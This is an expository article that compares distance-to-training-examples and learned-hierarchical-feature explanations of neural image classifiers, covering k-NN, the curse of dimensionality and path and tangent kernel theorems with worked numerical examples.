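# How Neural Image Classifiers Represent Inputs: Distance to Training Examples and Learned Hierarchical Features

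## The two accounts and the terms needed to compare them

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". Since 2012 the most accurate image classifiers have been neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using constants learned from labelled examples. Researchers describe what such a network does in two ways. In the distance account, the network labels an image by how close it is to stored training examples or summaries of them. In the hierarchy account, the network computes layers of features, each built from the layer before, and uses the last layer to choose the label.

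How close two images are depends on the space in which distance is measured. Two photographs can be far apart in their pixel values but close together in the values a network computes in its deep layers. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two accounts comes from writers having different spaces in mind.

### Images, layers and training

A computer stores an image as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels with three colour channels, which makes 1.44 million numbers. Two collections of much smaller images recur in the research. MNIST, described in *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 numbers each), 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10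 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. An image's numbers, written as one long list, are the coordinates of a point in pixel space, which has one axis per number.

The simplest classifier with adjustable constants computes a score for each class by multiplying each pixel value by a weight, then adding up the results and one further constant. Li and colleagues work through an image of four pixels with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. With their weights, the dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is between the two, so the classifier labels the image "dog", the class with the highest score.

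Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths describe the basic element of a neural network in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*. This element, a unit or "neuron", takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple non-linear function, usually one that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. Units are arranged in layers. The units in a layer work on the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs of the next layer. In a convolutional network, the early layers slide small patterns across the whole image and record how well each pattern matches at each position. Vision transformers, the basis of most large networks today, cut the image into patches and mix information between them at every layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an image is the image's representation at that layer,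 and it too is a point in a space. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a representation, responds to.

Training sets the network's weights using training examples, each of which is an image with its correct label. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, *w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η sets the step size. This repeats thousands of times with new batches. After training, the network consists of its weights, and the examples can be discarded. The distance account therefore needs an argument, because the trained network stores no images to compare an input with.

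### The nearest-neighbour rule in pixel space

The *k*-nearest-neighbour rule (*k*-NN) stores every training example. Given a new image, it computes the distance to each stored one, picks the *k* closest, and returns the label that most of them have. Two distances are common. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between matching pixels, and L2, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. The user chooses *k* by testing different values on held-out images. The rule needs almost no training, so most of the computation happens at prediction, which takes longer the more examples there are. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) points to a version of the rule in Alhazen's medieval *Book of Optics*.

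A toy example shows where pixel distance fails. The images are three by three pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, and each belongs to one of two classes. A "bar" is one full white column, and a "dot" is a single white pixel.

```
new image     stored bar    stored dot
1 0 0         0 1 0         1 0 0
1 0 0         0 1 0         0 0 0
1 0 0         0 1 0         0 0 0
```

The stored bar is the new image moved one pixel to the right. It differs from the new image in six pixels, so the L1 distance is 6 and the L2 distance is √6, about 2.45. The dot differs in only two pixels, so its L1 distance is 2 and its L2 distance is about 1.41. The dot is the nearest neighbour, so the rule gets the label wrong. More data of the same kind would not help much. Every possible dot differs from the new image in two or four pixels, and every other bar differs in six, so even with all nine dots and both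 other bars stored, the rule outputs "dot" for any *k*.

If we replace the nine pixel values with one number, the length of the longest unbroken vertical run of white, every bar becomes a 3 and every dot a 1. The distance between any two bars is then zero, and the same rule labels them correctly because it measures distance in a different space.

The toy example's result also holds for real photographs. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies: one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel, and one tinted. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

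The size of this disadvantage depends on the collection. *LapSum* (2025), a paper on sorting methods, gives *k*-NN figures for both collections, copied from 2020 work by Xie and colleagues. *CoSwin* (2025) gives results for networks trained from scratch on the same two collections. Larger current networks are first trained on a great many other images. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) continues training such a network on CIFAR-10. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) instead freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its representation, a test known as a linear probe.

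| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing among ten classes | about 10% | 10% | |
| *k*-NN on raw pixels | 97.2% | 35.4% | *LapSum* |
| ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, from scratch | 99.20% | 90.27% | *CoSwin* |
| CoSwin network, from scratch | 99.60% | 96.63% | *CoSwin* |
| Pretrained transformer, further trained on the task | – | 98.67–99.09% | *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* |
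| Four frozen pretrained transformers, linear probe on the final layer | – | 94.9–99.0% | Odonnat and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10 the gap is more than sixty percentage points, and using a different distance formula barely changes it. UT Austin's *CS376 Lecture 19* reports 38.6% accuracy for nearest neighbours under L1. On MNIST the pixel rule does fairly well, but it still makes about seven times as many errors as the best network in the table.

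Pixel distance works better on MNIST than in the toy case partly because MNIST's makers scaled every digit to the same size and centred it, which removes most of the shifts that made the rule fail there. In the historical error table that LeCun and colleagues keep, *k*-NN with L2 distance on unprocessed digits has an error of 5.0% in one experiment and 3.09% in another. Straightening slanted digits, removing noise and then blurring the images lowers the error to 1.80%. Also allowing for shifts of two pixels, with a slightly different distance formula, gives 1.22%. A 2007 version, whose distance lets one digit bend to fit another, reached 0.52%. That was better than the 0.8% of LeNet-5, a well-known convolutional network from 1998, though a committee of 35 convolutional networks reached 0.23% in 2012. Comparison with stored examples can thus work very well when the distance ignores variation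 that doesn't change which digit it is. People who knew how handwriting varies designed that distance by hand, and the question for networks is whether training produces a comparable one.

### The curse of dimensionality

The curse of dimensionality makes it hard to rescue pixel distance by collecting enough data that every new image has a near-identical stored example. Richard Bellman first articulated this problem in 1961, according to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026). Batra illustrates it with a grid in *Deep Learning*, a Georgia Tech lecture: if four points cover a line, covering a square at the same spacing takes 4² = 16 points, and a cube takes 4³ = 64.

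If *P* examples are spread evenly through a cube of side 1 in *d* dimensions, each has a volume of 1/*P* to itself, which is a small cube of side *P*^(−1/*d*). The distance from a new point to its nearest example shrinks in proportion to that side. Halving the distance therefore takes *P*′ examples, where (*P*′/*P*)^(−1/*d*) = 1/2, so the general rule is *P*′ = 2^*d* × *P*. That is four times the data in two dimensions, about a thousand times in ten, and about 10^15 times in fifty.

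A realistic value for *d* is 50. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, a benchmark of roughly ten million photographs. Effective dimension is the number of independent directions of variation that matter, which may be far below the number of pixels. With ten million examples and *d* = 50, the formula gives a spacing of 0.72, compared with 1 for a single example, so the extra data brings the nearest neighbour only slightly closer. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* separately treats a related problem, in which the distances between pairs of points become nearly equal, making "near" and "far" hard to distinguish, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension.

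The exact value of *d* matters a great deal, and estimates differ. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from how quickly the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours increase from one neighbour to the next. Depending on how many neighbours they used, they got 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values each. At 26 dimensions, halving the distance takes 67 million times the data, which is still impractical but far less than 10^15. They also trained networks to distinguish two dog breeds in artificial images whose intrinsic dimension they could set. The networks needed more training examples when the intrinsic dimension was higher, but enlarging the images, which adds pixels without adding variation, made almost no difference.

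But low dimension alone does not explain why networks beat pixel distance. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that methods that depend only on the distance between inputs can also benefit from data that fill few dimensions and from labels that vary smoothly. Networks, too, are subject to the curse of dimensionality. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* restates a 1982 theorem by Charles Stone: if all we know about a function is that it has *s* well-behaved derivatives, no method can make the error fall faster than *P* to the power −2*s*/(2*s* + *d*). For *s* = 1 and *d* = 50, that exponent is about −0.04. If networks still learn from ten million images, image labels must have further structure that the networks can use.

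### The hierarchy account

The hierarchy account proposes that this structure consists of parts made of smaller parts. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) uses the example of a dog, which consists of a head and limbs. The head consists of eyes, nose and mouth, and these consist of simple textures and edges. A network that finds edges first, then parts, then whole objects can discard details that do not affect the label at each step, such as the exact position of an eye, leaving fewer dimensions for the next step. The idea comes from the study of animal vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle and one place, and others that respond to the same angle over a wider area. They suggested that the second kind combine the outputs of the first. Kunihiko Fukushima built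 this arrangement into a layered network, the neocognitron, in 1980, and later convolutional networks kept its alternation of pattern detection and pooling over neighbouring positions. Researchers have since used trained networks to predict brain activity. Battleday and colleagues review studies in which the shallow layers best predict activity in early visual areas and the deeper layers best predict activity in higher ones. This resemblance makes the hierarchy account plausible but does not show how a network arrives at its label.

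Psychologists draw a similar contrast between models of how people categorize things. In exemplar models, people compare a new item with remembered instances of a category. In prototype models, they compare it with an average member, and in feature models, they check its properties.

### Five claims about distance

"The network works by distance" can mean at least five things, which need different evidence.

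| Claim | What the new image is compared with | Where the comparison happens | Does training shape that space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to examples in pixel space | individual training images | raw pixel values | no |
| Distance to examples in a learned space | individual training images | a layer's representation | yes |
| Distance to class means | one average point per class | a layer's representation, usually the last | yes |
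| Similarity of gradients | individual training images | gradients of the output with respect to the weights | sometimes |
| Distance measured by single neurons | a point fixed by the unit's own weights | the inputs to that unit | yes |

The pixel-space claim is the easiest to test, because computing the distances doesn't require a network. It would gain support if a network and pixel *k*-NN made the same mistakes on the same images, or if the network's errors were concentrated on test images far from all training images. It would lose support if the network gave an image the same label after a shift that moves it far in pixel space, or a different label after a change too small to see. The accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 already rules out plain *k*-NN as a description of what networks do, but it doesn't rule out a subtler comparison of pixels, with different weights in different regions.

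The natural test for a learned space is to run *k*-NN on a layer's representations and check whether the vote matches the network's own label, including when the network is wrong. Practitioners already search for similar images this way. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) uses representations from the second-to-last layer on the grounds that neighbours in pixel space change under minor noise. A match would not show which account is correct. If layers of features discard whatever is irrelevant to the label, images of one class will end up close together, and *k*-NN will work there whether or not the network uses distance. Better evidence would come from running the same test on an untrained network of the same design, finding the depth at which the match appears, and retraining without an image's nearest neighbours to see whether its label changes.

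A class mean is the average representation of one class's training examples, so the claim about means needs ten stored points for CIFAR-10 instead of fifty thousand. To test the claim, one can label each new image by its nearest class mean and count how often the network gives the same label. Agreement on the training images would be weak evidence, because the network was trained to separate them. The claim would fail for a class whose examples form separate clusters, such as sailing boats and container ships within "ship", because the mean would fall in the empty space between them. Comparing new images with individual examples could still work for such a class.

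A less intuitive measure of similarity compares gradients. The tangent kernel scores two images *x* and *z* by the dot product ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*z*), where ∇*f*(*x*) is the gradient of the network's output on *x* with respect to its weights. The score is large when a small change of weights that raises the output on one image also raises it on the other. Some proofs use path kernels, which add up this score over the course of training, to write the output as a weighted sum over training examples. Because such a sum follows from algebra, its existence is little evidence for either account. Experiments can show whether the similarity existed before training. If a tangent kernel fixed at the start performs as well as the trained network, learned features contribute little to performance. If the kernel becomes useful only after it changes during training, then training produced the similarity,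 and the hierarchy account may explain how. It would also matter whether the sum depends mostly on a few images that a person would call similar or on small contributions from thousands.

The claim about single neurons concerns the arithmetic inside a unit. An ordinary unit computes **w** · **x** + *b*, a weighted sum of its inputs **x** plus a constant, which keeps growing as the input moves further along the direction of the weights **w**. A unit that measured distance would respond most at one point **c** and less in every direction away from it, for instance as exp(−‖**x** − **c**‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how fast the response fades. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, build layers of this sort, in which every training example adds a stored point. Their design proves that a classifier can be built from distance-measuring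 units, but not that ordinary training produces them. The test for an ordinary network is to push a unit's input past the point where it supposedly responds most and see whether the response falls or keeps rising. This test requires inputs of varying length, because ‖**x** − **w**‖² = ‖**x**‖² + ‖**w**‖² − 2 **w** · **x**. If every input to a layer has the same length, as some normalisation steps ensure, a larger weighted sum always means a smaller distance to **w**, and both descriptions fit the unit equally well.

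## Proofs that a trained network is a weighted sum over its training examples

Although a trained network stores none of its training images, its output on a new image equals its output on that image before training plus one term for each training example. Several proofs published since 2018 give formulas for these terms. The proofs would strongly support the distance account if each term measured how close the new image is to one training example.

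*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) gives the most general result. A kernel machine is an older kind of model, *y* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*. The kernel *K* measures the similarity between the new input *x* and the training example *x*ᵢ, and it equals a dot product in some feature space. Each example has a coefficient *a*ᵢ, and *b* is a constant. Kernel machines keep their training examples and compare every new input with them, so a proof that networks are kernel machines seems to show that networks also work by comparison.

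### From gradient descent to a sum over examples

Domingos starts from ordinary gradient descent and lets the step size shrink to zero. The weights then move along a smooth path, known as gradient flow, and at each moment *t* every weight changes at the rate

d*w*ⱼ/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*w*ⱼ.

Now choose any input *x*, whether or not it is in the training set, and follow the output *f*(*x*) as the weights move. For simplicity the network has a single output. By the chain rule,

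d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = Σⱼ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*ⱼ)(d*w*ⱼ/d*t*) = −Σⱼ (∂*f*(*x*)/∂*w*ⱼ)(∂*L*/∂*w*ⱼ).

The loss *L* is a sum over training examples, and the weights affect the loss on example *i* only through the output *f*(*x*ᵢ). Using the chain rule again gives ∂*L*/∂*w*ⱼ = Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∂*f*(*x*ᵢ)/∂*w*ⱼ, where ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example *i* with respect to the output on that example. For half the squared error, ℓ′ᵢ is *f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ, the network's current error. Substituting this and adding over the weights first leaves

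d*f*(*x*)/d*t* = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ), with *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ).

*K*ₜ is the tangent kernel at time *t*. An example moves the output on *x* a lot when the network is still wrong about that example and the two gradients point the same way. Adding up these movements from the start of training to time *T* gives

*f*(*x*) after training = *f*(*x*) before training − Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) d*t*.

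To reach the form of a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫₀ᵀ *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) d*t*, then multiplies and divides each term by it. The result is *y* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*, where *b* is the untrained network's output on *x* and

*a*ᵢ = −∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) d*t* / ∫₀ᵀ *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ) d*t*.

The coefficient is therefore the negative of the loss derivative on example *i*, averaged over training with more weight on the moments when the tangent kernel was large. The proof applies to any model whose output is a differentiable function of its weights, including a straight line fitted to points, because it uses no facts about layers, convolutions or images. Domingos extends it to training on random batches by counting an example only at the steps whose batch contains it.

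### A model with one weight

The model *f*(*x*) = *wx* has a single weight, so we can work out every quantity in the theorem by hand. Let the only training example be *x* = 1 with target *y* = 2, and let the weight start at 0. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(*w* − 2)², gradient flow gives d*w*/d*t* = 2 − *w*. The solution is *w* = 2(1 − e^(−*t*)), which rises towards 2. The output at *x* = 3 is 3*w*, which tends to 6.

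The theorem gives the same number. The gradient of *wx* with respect to *w* is *x*, so the tangent kernel of two inputs *x* and *z* is *xz* throughout training. The path kernel *K*(*x*, *z*) after time *T* is therefore *xzT*, which gives *K*(3, 1) = 3*T* and *K*(1, 1) = *T*. The coefficient is the average of 2 − *w* along the path, which is 2(1 − e^(−*T*))/*T*, and *b* is 0 because the model starts at zero. At *T* = 5 the coefficient is about 0.397 and *K*(3, 1) is 15. Their product is 5.96, which equals 3*w* at that time.

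By this measure, the input 3 is three times as similar to the training example as the example is to itself, and the input 100 is a hundred times as similar. The most similar point is therefore not the closest one. Domingos notes that for linear models the path kernel reduces to the dot product of the inputs, and a dot product grows with the length of both vectors.

### Does the theorem rule out learned representations?

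Domingos concluded that the theorem "casts doubt on the common view" that deep learning works by discovering new representations of the data. On this reading, deep learning relies on predefined features, like other kernel methods. These features are the gradients of a function chosen by the network's designer, and gradient descent only selects among them. The trained weights are then a superposition of the training examples, which would explain how a network could compare a new image with all of them without storing any. Similarity here is between gradients, not pixels, and Domingos points out that the peaks of a sine wave can be far apart as inputs but close together in gradient space.

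One difficulty is that the coefficients depend on the query, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof. In an ordinary kernel machine, example *i* has one coefficient for all inputs. Here *a*ᵢ is an average weighted by *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ᵢ), so it changes with *x*. Suppose training lasts two units of time, and the network's output on some example is too low by 2 during the first unit and by 0.5 during the second. The tangent kernel between this example and query A is 3 during the first unit and 1 during the second, while for query B it is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both queries, so by that measure they are equally similar to the example. But the example adds 3 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5 to the output on A and 1 × 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 to the output on B. If a third query had tangent kernels of 1 and then −1, its path kernel would be zero and the last step of the proof would divide by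 zero, although the example would still add 1.5 to the output.

The term *b* also depends on the query, since it is the untrained network's output on *x*. If both *b* and the coefficients can vary with the query, any function *f* can be written in the form *y* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b* by setting every *a*ᵢ to zero and *b* to *f*(*x*). The theorem is informative because it gives particular values for the coefficients and *b*. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) described the question of whether path-kernel models form a wider class than kernel machines as still under discussion.

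A second difficulty is that the path kernel is not fully "predefined", because nobody can compute it until the training run has finished. The designer fixes the formula for *f* as a function of inputs and weights, but the gradients in the sum also depend on the weights at each moment of training.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, make an observation that shows what those gradients contain. In most networks the last layer is linear, so *f*(*x*) = **W** · **h**(*x*) + *c*, where **h**(*x*) is the representation that the earlier layers produce. The gradient of *f* with respect to **W** is **h**(*x*) itself. It follows that

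*K*ₜ(*x*, *z*) = **h**ₜ(*x*) · **h**ₜ(*z*) + 1 + (terms from the earlier layers).

If training makes the deep layers respond to eyes or wheels, those responses are part of the tangent kernel. The sum over examples then compares inputs using learned features, so it is not evidence against feature learning. Domingos's description fits best under lazy training, where the tangent kernel hardly changes, but in the networks people use, the kernel often changes a great deal.

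### The network's rate of change as a kernel machine

Courtois and colleagues avoid coefficients that depend on the query by stopping the derivation before the multiplication and division. In the equation for d*f*(*x*)/d*t*, the coefficients −ℓ′ᵢ are the same for every query, so the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. The trained network is the untrained network plus the accumulated output of a long series of kernel machines, each with a different kernel.

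They also prove a version for ordinary training, which takes a finite number of steps of sizes η₀, η₁ and so on. The integral becomes a sum over steps, with an error that scales with the sum of the squared step sizes. For a network with *q* outputs, the kernel becomes a *q* × *q* matrix, in which each entry measures how well the gradient of one output on the new image aligns with the gradient of one output on the example.

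Courtois and colleagues then tested whether the kernel helps explain what small networks do. In the first experiment, a three-layer network, ten units wide, learned to separate points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. It classified all 1,024 training points correctly. For several test points, they listed the 100 training points with the highest tangent-kernel similarity, after dividing out the lengths of the gradients. The lists were close to those based on straight-line distance.

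Distance in input space was less useful for another task. Each input was a row of 64 positions with a 1 at two of them (the peaks) and 0 elsewhere, and the label was 1 if position 32 was one of the peaks or lay between them. A row with peaks at 10 and 20 has label 0. Moving the second peak to 25 leaves the label at 0, while moving it to 40 changes the label to 1, yet both altered rows are √2 away from the original. The network still labelled all 2,016 possible rows correctly after training on 1,024 points. Rows that shared exactly one peak were the most similar by the normalised tangent kernel. These are also the nearest distinct rows by straight-line distance, so the ranking does not explain how the network labelled the rows correctly. Courtois and colleagues also found the ranking hard to interpret.

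In the largest experiment, the network received an image of a connected shape's outline and had to fill it in. A simple procedure solves this task exactly by moving along each row of pixels, counting the boundary crossings, and filling wherever the count is odd. After training on 10,000 shapes, a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for tasks that output an image, reached an overlap of 99.80% with the correct answer. It also filled some confusing shapes it had never seen. On a much more convoluted shape the overlap fell to 51%, so the network had not learned the exact procedure.

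This failure is weak evidence that networks only interpolate between known examples, though Courtois and colleagues read it as support for that view. They could not compute the shape-filling network's kernel because the calculation was too heavy, and they trained the network with an optimiser that their theorem does not cover. The theorem also holds for *f*(*x*) = *wx*, which can learn to double its input from a single example at *x* = 1 and then doubles every other number. The same paper reports a convolutional network, built specially for the one-dimensional filling task, that was trained on rows with ten boundary marks and then filled rows with twenty at an error of 10⁻⁷. A slightly different design did not converge. Whether a network extrapolated therefore depended on its architecture and training, and cannot be predicted from the fact that it can be written as a sum over its training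 examples.

### An exact version for finite training steps

In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed both the infinitely small steps and the coefficients that depend on the query. Their strict definition of a kernel machine requires a symmetric kernel, coefficients that don't depend on the query, and a constant *b*.

The error from finite steps arises because the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose a model's output is *w*² and one training step takes *w* from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, but the gradient at the start of the step is 2, which predicts a rise of only 2. The average gradient along the step is 3, which gives the exact rise. Bell and colleagues apply this correction to every step by averaging the new image's gradient along the straight line between the weights before and after the step. They then take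 the dot product of that average with the training example's gradient at the start of the line, because the step was calculated from that gradient.

This treats the new image and the training example differently, so the similarity is not symmetric. Bell and colleagues restore symmetry by marking whether each input belongs to the training set and computing its gradient features based on that marker. The same picture can then have two different feature vectors, one as a training example and one as a query. They note that this representation need not be continuous.

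In general the result is one kernel machine per training step. Two further conditions reduce these to a single one:

- The untrained network must give the same output for every input, so that *b* is constant. Setting all the last layer's weights to zero achieves this.
- The derivative of the loss with respect to the output must stay the same throughout training, so that each example keeps one coefficient.

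Classifiers can meet the second condition if, as in Bell and colleagues' work, the network's outputs are defined as the logarithms of the class probabilities. A classifier normally computes these probabilities from its class scores with the softmax function, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The loss is therefore minus one of the network's outputs, and its derivative is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others at every step. The derivative is not constant for squared error, or for the same classifier if the softmax counts as part of the loss.

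This choice moves the network's error from the coefficient into the kernel. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so an example adds little to the kernel once the network has learned it, although its coefficient stays constant. The kernel therefore depends on how well the network fitted each example throughout training.

Bell and colleagues tested the formula on three clusters of points in 100 dimensions, using a network with one hidden layer. With 100 sample points along each training step, the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, 200 sample points per step gave a close match, while using only the gradient at the start of each step, as earlier finite versions did, gave a poor match.

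The kernel did not behave like a measure of closeness. Its values for the training points were not proportional to their straight-line distances from the test point, and some points near the boundary between classes counted slightly more than others in their class. When the team used the kernel in a Gaussian process, a method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, confidence rose with distance from the training data in most directions, whereas a comparison with nearby examples should become less certain as the examples get further away. The one-weight model behaves the same way, since *K*(*x*, 1) = *xT* keeps increasing as *x* rises above 1.

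### The last layer alone

An earlier theorem avoids the training path entirely by treating only the last layer as the thing to explain. It comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Write **h**(*x*) again for the representation that enters the last layer and **W** for that layer's weights, so that the class scores are **W** **h**(*x*). Suppose training minimises the average loss over *n* examples plus a penalty λ‖**W**‖², with λ greater than zero, and reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Setting the gradient with respect to **W** to zero gives

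(1/*n*) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ **h**(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ + 2λ**W** = 0,

where ℓ′ᵢ now has one entry per class. Solving for **W** and multiplying by **h**(*x*) gives the theorem:

scores(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ (**h**(*x*ᵢ) · **h**(*x*)), with αᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ / (2λ*n*).

Here the coefficients do not depend on the query, and the kernel is the dot product of two representations. The equation holds only at a stationary point, and without a penalty it does not determine **W**. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.05 to the one-weight model gives *w* = 2/1.1, about 1.82. The coefficient is (2 − 1.82)/0.1, which is also about 1.82, and the output at *x* = 3 is 5.45. The input 3 is still three times as similar to the training example as the example is to itself.

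Ordinary training rarely stops exactly at a stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer with the penalty until it closely reproduces the original network's outputs. This took less than a minute for the 2014 convolutional network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The sum over examples then had a correlation close to 1 with the network's output probabilities on both training and test images.

A training image with a positive coefficient in the sum for a class raises that class's score for new images with similar representations, and one with a negative coefficient lowers it. In a collection of animal photographs, the network mislabelled 15 of 181 test antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the strongest negative contributors to the antelope score for all 12. These four images showed antelopes but were labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant.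 Yeh and colleagues infer that training on them made the network suppress the antelope score. In a nearest-neighbour vote, by contrast, a stored image labelled "zebra" adds a vote for "zebra" but does not subtract one from "antelope".

This theorem takes the representation **h** as given. The earlier layers affect the result only through **h**, and the proof would be the same if **h** were the raw pixels. The theorem therefore fits the hierarchy account well, since layers of features build a space and the last layer's scores are weighted sums of dot products in that space.

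Two results from kernel theory also support the point that a model can be a kernel machine and still learn features. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained so that their hidden features change. The trained network is again a sum over training examples, where each term is an error signal times a last-layer kernel that has adapted to the data. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) starts with an ordinary kernel machine, estimates from its predictions which input coordinates matter, and retrains it with those coordinates weighted more heavily. Repeating this lets the machine learn functions with a hierarchical structure, which many researchers had thought only neural networks could do efficiently.

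### Extensions to the optimisers used in practice

Practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) prove versions of the theorem for four common methods. For stochastic gradient descent, which uses random batches, the formula keeps its form but gives the expected output over the choice of batches, with an error proportional to the step size. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the formula compares the new image's current gradient with the example's earlier gradients, and older gradients count for less. RMSprop and Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so directions in which past gradients were large or erratic count for less in the kernel. For Adam, the error is proportional to the square root of the step size, so it shrinks more slowly as the steps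 get smaller.

These results imply that the similarity between two images depends partly on the optimiser. The same architecture, images and starting weights would give different kernels under Adam and under plain gradient descent. The proofs also require smooth activation functions, which strictly excludes the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative sums.

*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, a June 2026 sequel by Guo, He and Morel, derives the next correction for finite steps. The correction is a second sum over examples, multiplied by half the step size, that gives more weight to directions where the loss curves sharply. Random batches add a further term that combines the curvature of the network's output with the noise in the batch gradients.

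In the March paper, Guo and colleagues also tested which examples count as similar, using a task like the circle and disc of Courtois and colleagues but with a disc of radius 0.89, which almost touches the circle. The 100 nearest points by straight-line distance came from both classes. The 100 nearest by the tangent kernel came mostly from the class of the point in question after training, but not before. The gap between disc and circle was narrower than in Courtois and colleagues' task, which probably explains why the two papers disagree about how closely the kernel follows ordinary distance. Guo and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could separate the two classes using the gradients alone, but this adds little, because any network that has a linear last layer and classifies its training set perfectly would pass the same test. The gradients contain the last layer's inputs, so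 such a network is itself a linear function of its gradients.

Guo and colleagues also show that a hidden unit can keep test error high if no training example activates it. They fitted the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 with six hidden units, using inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit was active only for inputs above 2, so its gradient was zero on every training example and training never changed it. But test inputs above 2 activated it, which kept the test error high. In the theorem's terms, this unit's effect belongs entirely to *b*, the output of the untrained network, and the sum over examples can't correct it. In a network trained on images of handwritten digits, the tangent-kernel similarity between those digits and the letters M, N, U, V and A was uniformly low.

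### Why a weighted sum need not measure distance

Every kernel defines a distance. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), a later statement of the exact path kernel, calls the kernel "a spatial metric" for this reason. The squared distance between two inputs in the kernel's feature space is *K*(*x*, *x*) + *K*(*z*, *z*) − 2*K*(*x*, *z*). But the prediction uses only *K*(*x*, *z*), and the other two terms can reverse the ranking. The one-weight model shows this when trained until *w* is almost 2.

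| Input *x* | Path kernel with the example at 1 | Distance from the example in gradient space | Trained output | Nearest-neighbour output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −*T* | 2√*T* | −2 | 2 |
| 1 | *T* | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3*T* | 2√*T* | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 10*T* | 9√*T* | 20 | 2 |

The inputs −1 and 3 are equally far from the only training example, but the weighted sum outputs −2 for the first and 6 for the second. Any function that depends only on distance to that example would give both inputs the same output. A nearest-neighbour rule, for instance, returns 2 for every input because 2 is the only label it has stored. The weighted sum instead recovers the rule that produced the label.

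For some kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖*x* − *z*‖²/2σ²) and the dot product between feature vectors of equal length, high similarity always means a small distance. Even then, the network would resemble a nearest-neighbour vote only if a few close examples supplied most of the sum and each one favoured its own label. Bell and colleagues found, however, that most of the contributions to a prediction in their networks reflected a change in the network's internal representation that drew on a wide range of the training data.

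The proofs show that, under their conditions, training changes the output on a new image only through the gradients of the training examples, apart from terms for weight penalties and finite steps. This holds for a fitted straight line as well as for a deep network with elaborate features.

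## Comparing networks that learn features with networks that do not

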